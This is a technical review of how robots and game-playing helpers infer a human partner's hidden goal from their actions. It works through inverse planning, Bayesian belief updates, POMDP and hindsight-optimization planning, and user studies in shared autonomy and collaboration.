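# Inferring a Human Partner's Intentions in Robotics and Games, and the Need for a Known Environment Model

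## Helping a person whose goal is hidden: the problem and its terms

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to do from their actions so far. Robots and computer-controlled game characters need it whenever they must help before receiving instructions. They must then choose actions that serve the inferred goal while accounting for the chance that the inference is wrong.

In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a person attach a seat and a back to the base of a small chair, with two bolts for each part, while a robot arm handed over bolts and screwdrivers. The person could start with either part and did not say which, so the robot had to see where the person was working and fetch the matching tool. One of the two neural networks that the team trained finished the chair only when the person worked in one particular order. The team also found that a robot could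 start to hand over a tool before the person was ready for it.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same difficulty in a kitchen. A person asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, which could be the first step in making either pasta or rice. The robot considers pasta more likely, but becomes more confident only when the person adds pasta to the pot.

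Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, point out that giving a robot instructions is work in itself, and that people in user studies preferred robots that learn their habits by watching. They score a robot's help by comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the person worked alone, taking the gain in the value of finished goals and subtracting any rise in the total cost of the actions taken. A robot that fetches the wrong thing can score below zero, because the person has to undo its work. *MindZero* (2026), which tests helpers in a simulated block-building task, explains that a helper that guesses the goal late has little left to help with, while one that guesses early may pursue the wrong goal.

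### Where the problem comes up

*Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews roughly three years of research, mostly on physical robots, and describes four common settings.

In a handover, the robot has to predict which object the person wants to give or receive, and where the exchange will happen. In a shared workspace, the person and robot take turns on the same assembly, or the robot holds parts and supplies tools. It is then useful for the robot to know the order in which the person plans to do the steps, and even an object with few parts can be assembled in a great many orders.

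In shared autonomy, a person and a robot jointly control one machine. The person may be steering a robot arm with a joystick, perhaps because of a disability, and their input is partial or imprecise. The robot guesses the target and adds its own motion. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the usual blend as a weighted average of their two commands, so a low weight on the robot's command lets the person override the robot.

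Social navigation is the problem of moving among people without colliding with or alarming them. Hoffman and colleagues note that robots in this setting rarely reason about goals. These robots mostly predict where someone will be in the next few moments.

Cooperative computer games are another setting, convenient for research because their rules are explicit. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, built a game called Collaborative Ghostbuster for their experiments. A human player hunts ghosts through a maze. Only the player can shoot, and a computer-controlled dog has to herd the right ghost towards the player. Many later studies use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced that version to measure how well people and trained agents coordinate.

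Researchers in this area use the word "intention" inconsistently. Hoffman and colleagues found that it can mean a strategy, a location, a choice among objects or a future trajectory, and they call for better definitions. They also found that most systems choose among a few options in a narrow domain and look only a short way ahead. The mathematical treatments do define a goal precisely, as something that determines a reward.

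### The terms

The ghost game is small enough to illustrate the basic terms. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. With a single ghost, it consists of the positions of the player, the dog and the ghost. An *action* is a move available to the player or the dog. Each can go in four directions, so there are 16 joint actions. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state *s′* after joint action *a* in state *s*, written P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The player and the dog always move as intended, but the ghost can move at random. The *reward* is a number that scores an action or outcome, and in this game it is nonzero only for the move that kills the ghost. The *environment model* consists of the dynamics and the reward.

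A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A problem with these parts is a *Markov decision process* if the next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

All of this assumes that the helper can see the whole state. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The helper receives observations that carry some information about the state, and it keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, explain that the belief is convenient because it holds everything in the past observations and actions that matters for the next decision, yet does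 not grow as the history does. A policy for a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, so it can favour an action that brings little immediate reward but reveals useful information. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows at a junction to find out what the pedestrians mean to do.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) fits the helper's problem into this frame. The person picks a goal at the start and keeps it until the task ends. The helper sees the world and the person's actions perfectly, and only the goal is hidden. The full state therefore consists of the visible situation *s* and the hidden goal *g*, and the helper's belief reduces to a probability for each goal, which it updates from the person's actions.

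### What a model-based helper must be given

A helper that infers goals and plans in this way needs five inputs.

1. **The states and actions.** Someone has to decide what counts as a situation and what each party can do in it. The choice has consequences for computation. By Nguyen and colleagues' count, a maze with *m* positions and *n* ghosts has on the order of *m* to the power *n* + 2 states, so 100 positions and three ghosts already give about ten billion.

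2. **The dynamics.** The helper must be able to predict the result of its own actions and the person's. In a game these are the rules. For a flying robot or a cluttered kitchen they can be hard to write down. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that fitting an accurate model of the dynamics can be harder than learning to do the task.

3. **The goal set, with a reward for each goal.** Fern and colleagues give two examples, the dishes a person might cook and the folders a computer user might be looking for. The helper also needs starting probabilities for the goals. Goal sets vary enormously in size. The chair task turns on a choice between two parts, while the Minecraft building task in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Fu and colleagues stress a plain limit: a helper that reasons only over its list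 cannot find a goal that is missing from it.

4. **A rule linking reward to human behaviour.** This is the *partner model*. It states how likely each action would be if the person had a given goal. A common choice is the *noisily rational* model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still happen. Simpler rules exist too. Fu and colleagues suggest scoring a goal by how closely the direction of the person's joystick input matches the motion that the robot would make towards it.

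5. **A way to observe what the person does.** Fern and colleagues assume perfect sight of every action. Physical robots work from cameras, joysticks, touchscreens or eye trackers. Even a clean record of actions may need sorting, as Patel and Chernova note, because people interleave several tasks and do things that serve none of them.

The environment model consists of the dynamics and the rewards. The partner model describes how rewards lead to behaviour. Both models are defined in terms of states and actions. Observation is a sensing problem and belongs to neither model.

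A noisily rational partner model depends on the environment model, because it compares how well different actions serve each goal, and that depends on where the actions lead and how valuable the outcomes are. An error in the dynamics or the rewards can therefore cause the helper to misread the person as well as plan badly.

In 2018, Reddy and colleagues criticized earlier shared-autonomy systems because they tended to assume that the dynamics, the set of goals and the person's policy for a given goal were all known. In 2026, Patel and Chernova found that designers of systems that infer a goal and then plan towards it still supply the set of goals, the association between actions and goals, and the person's policy.

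### An example: the junction

A small example shows how the parts of the problem relate. A person stands at a junction in a kitchen and is heading for either a cooking pot or a shelf of plates. Each step costs 1. The first step changes the remaining distances as follows.

| First step | Steps then left to the pot | Steps then left to the plate shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 4 |
| Right | 4 | 2 |

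The helper knows these distances, and its starting belief gives each goal a probability of one half. It will see which way the person steps, but it cannot see which goal the person has.

We now have four of the five inputs. The states are the positions, and the person's first action is a step left or right. The table gives the relevant part of the dynamics. The reward is −1 per step until the person reaches the goal, which is either the pot or the shelf. Observation is perfect. We still need the partner model. The first step reveals the goal if the person always takes the shorter way, but gives no information about it if the person picks a direction by tossing a coin. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases, and the helper needs a rule that specifies where.

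### Methods, and three views on where the knowledge should come from

Hoffman and colleagues sort existing methods for inferring goals by technique. Bayesian methods compute a probability for each goal from the observations. They can need little computation and be easy to interpret, but they depend heavily on the designer's modelling choices and on the starting probabilities. Methods based on Markov decision processes and POMDPs model the interaction over time and link the inference to the robot's choice of action. They also require explicit modelling, and in their basic forms they are less accurate than neural networks.

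Supervised learning methods, including neural networks, learn to predict goals directly from recorded behaviour. In a study that the review covers, Tsitos and colleagues collected 400 examples of people reaching for one of four object positions and trained classifiers to predict the target. Such methods assume less about how people behave, but they need good data about people, which Hoffman and colleagues consider hard to collect, especially in specialised tasks.

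Classifying methods by technique does not settle who or what should provide the environment model and the partner model, or whether the helper needs them in explicit form. For example, a neural network that recognises goals can still feed a planner that works from hand-written dynamics. Researchers hold three main views on these questions.

One view is that the developer should supply the model, writing down the dynamics, the goals, their rewards and a rule for human behaviour, so that the helper can infer and plan from these. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that robots already plan with models of physics and should plan with models of human thinking in the same way. The helper must still estimate the person's true reward from behaviour, using the supplied account of how people act on their rewards. Fern and colleagues add that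 a helper that reasons from a model can be useful in situations its developer never foresaw.

Another view is that the helper should learn the missing parts and still plan. Fern and colleagues also allow for this. Their helper may start with only the list of goals, then learn how the person acts and how often each goal comes up, initially assuming that the person is close to rational. Patel and Chernova's robot learns a user's goals and habits by passive observation. Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, accept that most hand-crafted symbolic models cannot scale to the complexity of real settings. They want the person and robot to build and update an explicit model together as they work.

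The remaining view is that developers should train the helper directly. Its policy maps observations to actions, and any information about the person's goal stays implicit in the network. Reddy and colleagues used *model-free learning*, trial and error without a model to plan with, to train an assistant for people landing a simulated spacecraft or a real quadrotor drone. Xu and colleagues trained their workbench robot on recorded demonstrations, arguing that hand-designed systems take expertise to build and transfer poorly to new tasks. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an Overcooked partner with many simulated cooks in many kitchen layouts, then tested it with 73 people in kitchens not used in training. Their network also learns to predict the next state, but these predictions shape what it learns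 and are not used for planning.

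## With a supplied model: inferring the person's goal from their actions

A helper that has all five inputs can infer a person's goal by *inverse planning*, which finds the goals that would make the person's actions sensible, rather than the actions that would serve a given goal. For every goal on its list, the helper works out how good each available action would be and turns these values into probabilities that the person would choose each action. It then shifts its belief towards the goals that made the person's actual choice likely.

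### The calculation

The first step is to compute the long-run value of each action, written *Q*. For goal *g*, this is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on:

*Q*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [ *R*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s′*, *a′*) ]

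Both halves of the environment model appear here, the dynamics as P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) and the goal's reward as *R*<sub>*g*</sub>. The last term accounts for the rewards that follow the move. Because the value of a state depends on the values of later states, planners usually compute *Q* by working backwards from the goal. They have to repeat the calculation for every goal on the list, since each has its own reward.

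The second step uses the noisily rational partner model to turn values into predictions of behaviour:

P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(*β* *Q*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, *a*)) / Σ<sub>*a′*</sub> exp(*β* *Q*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, *a′*))

The number *β* (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At *β* = 0 every action is equally likely, and as *β* grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. An action worth *d* more than another is exp(*βd*) times as likely, so only differences in value matter. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying *β* by ten, so a value of *β* means little without the units of the reward. The dynamics and rewards affect this step only through *Q*.

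The third step is Bayes' rule. The helper multiplies its old belief in each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, which statisticians call the *likelihood*:

new belief in *g* ∝ P(*a* | *s*, *g*) × old belief in *g*

It then divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1, and repeats the update after the next action. The starting belief, or *prior*, is the developer's estimate of how common each goal is.

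If the helper sees the person's actions, the third step needs no further knowledge of the environment. But some helpers see only where the person ends up, so they need the dynamics a second time, separately from their use in *Q*. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a helper for a simulated maze in which a move goes in the intended direction 95% of the time and sideways otherwise. Because a sideways step might be a choice or a slip, the helper multiplies the probability that the person chose each possible action by the probability that the action would lead to the observed position, then adds up the results.

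### The junction example, solved

In the junction example, each step counts as −1. If the person is going to the pot, stepping left leaves two more steps, for a value of −3, and stepping right leaves four more, for a value of −5. If they are going to the plate shelf, left has a value of −5 and right has a value of −3.

With *β* = 1, a person heading for the pot steps left with probability *e*<sup>−3</sup> / (*e*<sup>−3</sup> + *e*<sup>−5</sup>), which is 0.88. A person heading for the shelf steps left with probability 0.12. Starting from even odds, a helper that sees a step to the left raises its belief in the pot to

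(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88.

The remaining distances come from the dynamics, and the step penalty comes from the reward. If the penalty were only 0.1 per step, the same movement would raise the belief that the pot is the goal from 0.50 to just 0.55, because a wrong turn would reduce the person's reward very little.

Changing *β* has a similar effect. The table assumes the two goals are at opposite ends of a straight corridor, which fits the distances given earlier.

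| *β* | Belief in the pot after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

A helper with a high *β* commits to a guess early and is badly misled by a stray step, while one with a low *β* waits for more evidence. The guess also depends on the prior. If people at this junction go to the shelf nine times out of ten, one step left with *β* = 1 raises the helper's belief that the person is heading for the pot from 0.10 to only 0.45, so the shelf remains the better guess.

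The helper can use the same quantities to predict what the person will do next. It averages the action probabilities over the goals, weighting each goal by the helper's current belief in it. If the helper starts with even odds and sees the person step left once, it expects another step left with probability 0.79. This is lower than 0.88 because the person might be heading for the shelf.

### Where the method comes from

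Inverse planning began as an account of how people understand one another. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) described this understanding as inverting a model of an agent that tends to act rationally within the limits of its surroundings. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave the fullest version of the account and compared it with human judgments in three experiments.

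In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three lettered goals. The experimenters told them that each dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap, viewers rated the goal just beyond the gap as less likely, since a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. The same movement counted much less against that goal when the wall was solid, so the viewers' judgments depended on the maze's dynamics as well as the dot's movement.

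Baker and colleagues compared the viewers' ratings with the predictions of several models. A version of inverse planning that allowed the goal to change had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82. It could account for a detour only as noise, so its best-fitting *β* was lower, at 0.5 compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal version.

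The experimenters drew the dots' paths themselves, so these correlations measure agreement with human observers, not how often a helper would identify a real person's goal. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave the models an advantage by supplying the cost of each move and the rules of movement, which nobody had spelled out to the viewers. They considered it plausible that people bring such assumptions with them, and called for experiments to check.

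A second line of work, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates an unknown reward function from behaviour. The problem is ambiguous because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed this ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described each route by features such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and required the model to match the average features of the routes that people took. Of the many probability distributions over routes that match these averages, they chose the one with the greatest entropy because it adds no further assumptions. When outcomes are not random, this makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

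The maximum-entropy formula is close to the noisily rational formula, but it applies to whole routes instead of single actions. The two differ when routes branch unevenly. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own, while the other two share a first road and then split. The noisily rational formula gives the lone route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route one third. The two formulas agree at the kitchen junction if we count only the best route after each first step.

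Ziebart and colleagues tested both noise formulas on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road map supplied the dynamics, with more than 300,000 road segments as states, and the researchers estimated the drivers' costs from a training set. On 7,403 other trips, with the start and destination given, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model overlapped with the driver's real route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The difference between the two noise formulas was small but statistically significant.

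The same model can infer an unknown destination. For each candidate, it compares the routes still open from the driver's present position with those that were open at the start. A driver who has gone a long way west has only poor routes left to the eastern candidates, so those candidates become less probable. In one of the paper's examples, two western destinations remained, and their relative probabilities depended mostly on the prior. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a later refinement of this approach the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

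### Cheaper ways to score a goal

Solving a planning problem for every goal can take too long for a robot that must react several times a second, so developers often replace part of the calculation with a faster method.

One option is to solve the planning problems beforehand and store a policy for each goal. Lin and colleagues compute the best action for each of nine subtasks in each position of their maze. They also use a simpler noise model, in which the person takes the best action with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random from all the actions, including the best one. This makes all mistakes equally likely, however serious they are. With a *q* of 0.9, one step left at the junction would raise the belief that the goal is the pot to 0.95, whether the wrong turn added two steps or twenty. The noisily rational formula would treat the step left as much stronger evidence if the wrong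 turn added twenty.

Distance can also substitute for the value of a position. If people can walk freely in any direction at a constant speed, the value of heading for a target depends only on its straight-line distance. This is still inverse planning, but the dynamics are simple enough that a single formula gives the value without any search.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, go further and drop the planner from the inference altogether. Their system, first released in March 2026, pairs a drone with a person who steers a ground vehicle. It scores each remaining task by

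exp(−0.3 × distance + 1.0 × alignment),

where alignment is 1 if the person is moving straight towards the task, 0 if they are moving at right angles to it, and −1 if they are moving directly away. Take a person who is 4 metres from one task and heading straight for it, with a second task 6 metres away at right angles. The scores are about 0.82 and 0.17, which gives the first task a share of 83%. (Fang and colleagues write the weight on alignment as *β*, but it has nothing to do with rationality.)

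The system then takes a weighted average of the new scores and its previous belief, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply them. Under Bayes' rule, ten steps in the same direction count for far more than one. With averaging, old evidence fades, and a steady set of scores moves the belief towards 83% but no further. The resulting belief is less certain, but it adjusts quickly if the person turns around.

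In real trials in a 12-by-6-metre room, the system's top guess matched the person's next completed task 95.0% of the time. In simulation the figure was 84.0%, with 90.6% for purposeful movement and 70.7% for deliberately ambiguous movement. Teams finished 25.4% faster in the real trials and 23.0% faster in simulation than teams with a drone that always went to the nearest unfinished task. This speedup can't be attributed to the inference alone, because the faster drone also had rules for meeting the person at tasks that needed both of them and for avoiding tasks the person was already handling, which the comparison drone lacked.

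The maze experiments help show when such shortcuts are safe. Baker and colleagues included a rule that picked a goal using only the direction of the dot's latest movement. Its correlation with the viewers' ratings was 0.96, almost as high as the best planner's. The rule failed when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was informative. Viewers who had seen the dot go around a wall with a gap rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another, while the rule rated the two goals about equally likely. Straight-line distance has a related weakness, since a person who has to walk around a counter may take several steps away from their target.

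Learning can also replace the formula. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) trained a neural network to interpret brief pushes on a robot arm without modeling what a rational person would do. The network classifies each push as a request to guide the arm, make it yield space, slow it down, stop it or switch its target. It scored 0.904 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight.

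A likelihood that takes little computation removes some or all of the planning from the inference, but all of these methods still need someone to list what the person might want. Lin and colleagues specify nine subtasks. Fang and colleagues need the location of each task, which their system gets from its cameras. Song and colleagues fix five kinds of request and, for a switch, two possible targets.

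### An experiment with people

The methods above would be of little use if a robot's wrong guesses annoyed people or slowed them down. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested this in an early experiment with human participants, reported in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They recruited 234 people online and analysed results from 196, excluding those who failed attention checks or were affected by a technical error.

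Each participant directed a cartoon figure around a screen with five or six tasks on it. Either partner could do some tasks alone, while others required both to be present. The participant clicked on a task and the figure travelled to it, while a simulated robot chose its own tasks. The aim was to finish everything as quickly as possible. Everyone worked with three robots over 45 rounds:

- The *fixed* robot made a plan at the start and kept to it unless the plan became impossible.
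- The *reactive* robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task.
- The *predictive* robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it inferred the choice from the figure's movement, using the noisily rational formula with values based on straight-line distance. The researchers made the figure move along a curve, partly because real people seldom walk in straight lines and partly so that the robot would sometimes be wrong. It was wrong in about 27% of time steps on average, and in up to 41% in some layouts.

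Prediction still helped, despite an error rate of more than a quarter. Rounds with the reactive robot were 0.52 seconds faster on average than those with the fixed robot, and the robot that inferred the target saved a further 0.47 seconds. The robot that was told the target saved 0.69 seconds over the reactive one, so inference provided most of the speed benefit of knowing the target. Participants also rated their partners on seven-point scales for qualities such as fluency and trustworthiness. The inferring robot scored 0.91 points higher than the reactive robot, and the robot that was told the target scored 1.44 points higher.

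Liu and colleagues attribute this robustness to constant replanning. The robot assumed that the person would go to the inferred target and then follow the best joint plan for the remaining tasks. People often did not, but the robot corrected the plan as soon as their movement departed from it, so its mistakes did not last long. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the inferring robot completed slightly more of the one-person tasks than the robot with perfect knowledge. They suspect that wrong guesses sometimes sent it to a different task that also needed doing.

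The experiment was easier than a physical collaboration because participants chose the targets but did not control the movement, so the robot never observed their hesitations or changes of direction. The task locations were also known exactly, and every target was on the list.

How much inference helps depends heavily on the task. In Lin and colleagues' maze, the best helper earned an average of 776.07 points when it was given the simulated person's current subtask, 775.21 when it inferred the subtask, and 773.42 when it had no information. The helper could do well by completing subtasks regardless of what the person was doing. A simpler helper, which always acted as if its single best guess were correct, gained more from inference, rising from 754.47 points with no information to 763.13.

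### When the goal changes midway

The basic calculation assumes that the person keeps one goal, so if they change their mind, the old evidence still counts. In the kitchen corridor, suppose the person takes two steps towards the pot and then one step back. With *β* = 1, the calculated probability that the pot is their goal rises to 0.98 and then drops only to 0.88.

The helper can respond faster to a change of goal if, before each new observation, it moves some of its belief from each goal to the others. If it gives a switch between steps a probability of 10%, its belief in the pot falls to 0.49 after the step back. However, this also makes it less sure of the goal of a person who has not changed their mind. Baker and colleagues' best model of the viewers' ratings worked this way. Hoffman and colleagues give another reason to let old evidence fade. People adapt to the robot's own behaviour,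 so conclusions about them soon go out of date.

Fading is less suitable for tasks that share many steps. If someone chops vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew, the chopping is still relevant. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, November 2025) presents a method that tries to work out which past actions still count. The robot has a list of recipes and a *policy bank*, a store of action sequences that would produce each dish. It keeps track of several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. After every new action, it adds that action to each subset and checks whether the result still fits a stored sequence.

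If at least one subset fits, the robot assumes that the person has not changed their mind; otherwise, it infers that they have, as when someone who seems to be making a salad picks up chocolate. It then looks for a new explanation by discarding past actions, starting with the most specialised and keeping those that many recipes share, until the remaining actions and the new one could belong to the same dish. It keeps up to three such explanations and chooses its next action based on all of them.

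The steps can be ordered in too many ways to compute exact probabilities for the recipes, so Ghose and colleagues trained a classifier on 300,000 sampled sequences, 10,000 for each recipe. It identified the right recipe in 86.8% of the sequences held back for testing.

The main experiment used simulated people and 30 recipes. These made 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, and the researchers ran each pair three times. One type of simulated person never switched, another switched once and otherwise made no mistakes, and a third switched once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. Without mistakes, a session took 28.7 steps on average.

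The researchers compared their method with three others. The closest of these, *recursive Bayesian* inference, updates a belief as described above and allows for goal switches, but relies on a short history of actions. The other two choose robot actions that help reveal the goal, but assume that it stays the same. When the simulated person switched, the new method settled on the right recipe soonest, guessed correctly most often and wasted the fewest steps. When the person did not switch, it stopped making wrong guesses not much sooner than recursive Bayesian inference, with both doing so about halfway through the session.

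The comparison does not isolate the value of detecting switches, because the new method also chooses robot actions that prompt the person to reveal the goal, while the closest competing method only observes the person. The only evidence from physical robots is one demonstration in which a researcher began a berry smoothie and changed to a fruit parfait. The robot recognised the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. With recursive Bayesian inference, it did not recognise the change until the last step.

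The test for a switch is also stricter than a noisily rational model, under which a mistake is unlikely but possible. In this test, an action either fits a stored sequence or does not, so a slip, or a sensible way of cooking that the bank omits, can look like a change of mind. A real change can also go unnoticed at first if the old and new recipes share the next few steps.

### When the true goal is not on the list

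Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another. Suppose the person in the corridor is going to a fridge two steps to the left, but the developer omitted the fridge from the list. After two steps, with *β* = 1, the helper's belief that the person is going to the pot is 0.98. The person then stops and opens the fridge, which would delay a trip to the pot and a trip to the shelf by the same amount, so it is equally unlikely under both goals. The helper's belief in the pot therefore stays at 0.98, although neither goal explains what the person just did.

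The total that the helper divides by is the probability it gave to the observed action before seeing it, averaged over all the goals. A run of low totals suggests that a goal is missing from the list or that the partner model is wrong. Baker and colleagues used a similar measure to compare whole families of goals. In their third experiment, some of the dots made long detours through the same intermediate point. A model that allowed for such stops gave the paths a far higher probability than models with only a final destination, and it also matched the viewers' judgments best.

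A developer can also add an entry for "something else", under which the person chooses actions at random. If this entry has a prior of 0.10 in the corridor, and the pot and the shelf have 0.45 each, its probability rises to 0.39 after the person steps left and back again twice. This increase suggests that the helper's list may be inadequate, and the helper could stop and ask, but it doesn't show what the person wants.

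The cooking robot has no such entry. If the person's actions fit none of its 30 recipes, it infers that they have switched to another listed recipe and searches the list again. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on explicit banks of goals and policies, and plan to remove the need for a predefined list of goals.

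## With a supplied model: choosing actions while the goal is uncertain

Inverse planning gives the helper a probability for each goal, but the helper must act before it knows which goal the person has. Suppose the helper at the kitchen junction has time for one job. It can fetch an onion, which is worth +10 if the person is heading for the pot and −10 if they are heading for the plate shelf, where the onion would be in their way. Or it can wash a bowl, which is worth +4 in either case.

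After the person steps left, the helper's probability that the goal is the pot is 0.88. Fetching the onion is then worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 10, or about 7.6, which is more than washing the bowl is worth. Before the step, the probability is 0.50 and fetching is worth 0, so the helper should wash the bowl. The two jobs are equally good when the probability is 0.70.

### Acting on a single guess

The simplest planner picks the most likely goal and treats it as certain. At a belief of 0.60, such a helper would fetch the onion, which is worth only 2 on average, and leave the bowl unwashed. To avoid this, developers often make the helper wait until its confidence passes a threshold, but it can then miss useful work. With a threshold of 0.80, the helper stands idle at 0.60, when it could be washing the bowl, and at 0.75, when fetching the onion is already worth 5 on average.

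In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call this approach *predict-then-act*. They accept that it works in simple scenes with few goals. But in a cluttered scene, the robot may be unable to tell which object the person wants until the person has almost reached it.

Shared autonomy systems often use a softer version, blending the person's commands with the robot's and giving the robot more weight as its confidence grows. Javdani and colleagues compared their method with a blend in which confidence is max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the nearest target and *D* is a fixed limit, so the robot gives no help when the target is farther away than *D*. Averaging is quick and simple, but the system never evaluates the combined command. If the person steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the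 averaged command steers into the post.

### Planning with the whole belief

A POMDP planner compares actions under all the goals at once and also counts what the helper will learn along the way. The value of action *a* at belief *b* is

*Q*(*b*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *b*(*g*) *R*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*b′*)]

The sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the goals. In the last term, *b′* is the belief after the next observation, *V*(*b′*) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on, and E is the average over everything the helper might observe. This term gives a higher score to actions that bring useful evidence.

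Suppose that the person at the junction is hidden behind a pillar and the helper has one turn before it must choose a job. Moving aside would lower its reward by 1 but let it see the person's next step, while staying put would do neither. Half of the time the person will step left, and the helper will fetch the onion for a reward of 7.6. Otherwise it will wash the bowl for 4. The average is 5.8, or 4.8 after subtracting 1 for the move, which is more than the 4 that the helper would get without looking.

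This calculation is easy for two goals and one observation. With more, the planner has to consider every observation that could follow every action, then every action that could follow that, and the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. Javdani and colleagues cite a proof by Fern and Tadepalli that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for an assistant that only suggests actions for a person to accept or reject, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Fern and Tadepalli also showed that there is a limit to how far a simple greedy rule can fall behind the best possible assistant.

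A popular shortcut, which researchers call *QMDP* or *hindsight optimization*, replaces the whole expression with an average:

*Q*(*b*, *a*) ≈ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *b*(*g*) *Q*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in state *s* if the helper knew that the goal was *g*. The helper solves an ordinary planning problem for each goal and weights the resulting values by how likely it believes each goal to be, as in the onion calculation above. This in effect assumes that the goal will become clear immediately after the current action.

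The assumption is optimistic, and it removes any reason to look for evidence. Behind the pillar, a hindsight planner calculates as if the goal will be revealed on the next turn whatever it does. It therefore values staying put at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and moving aside at 6, which is the same amount minus a penalty of 1 for moving. It stays put, gets no evidence about the goal, and washes the bowl.

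The same thing happens in any problem of this kind. Under the approximation, the value of the future is the sum of the values for the separate goals, weighted by the beliefs. An observation may raise or lower a belief, but on average the new belief equals the old one. The expected gain from watching is therefore always zero, so a hindsight planner will never give up any reward to watch.

This does little harm when evidence arrives anyway, as it does at every moment when a person is using a joystick, and the fast calculation helps a robot that must respond immediately. Javdani and colleagues also see an advantage in not gathering information deliberately. To do so, the robot would have to move the arm to a place where people with different goals would steer differently, and earlier studies suggest that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

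### Tests of hindsight planning with people

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) gave a robot arm a list of objects, the hand positions from which it could grasp each one, and a penalty for every moment spent away from them. The penalty was constant at a distance and fell steadily close to the target, since people tend to move quickly at first and slow down to line up the hand. The system used this penalty to work out both how a person with each goal would steer and how the robot should move. To keep the planning simple, it assumed the person would stop steering and leave the rest to the robot. The later version ran 50 times a second.

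The system inferred the goal only from the person's joystick input. The arm's motion would have been misleading evidence because the robot partly caused it, so using it would have made the robot more confident in its existing estimate of the goal.

Ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight planning and once with blending, the weighted-average method. They were significantly faster with hindsight planning and moved the joysticks less. But their willingness to use the system, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.1 for hindsight planning and 4.9 for blending, a difference that was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending, and one person disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

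The recordings suggest one reason. A participant who preferred blending sometimes pushed against the robot's help because the supplied cost function led the robot along a route the participant did not want. This would have happened even if the robot had known the goal.

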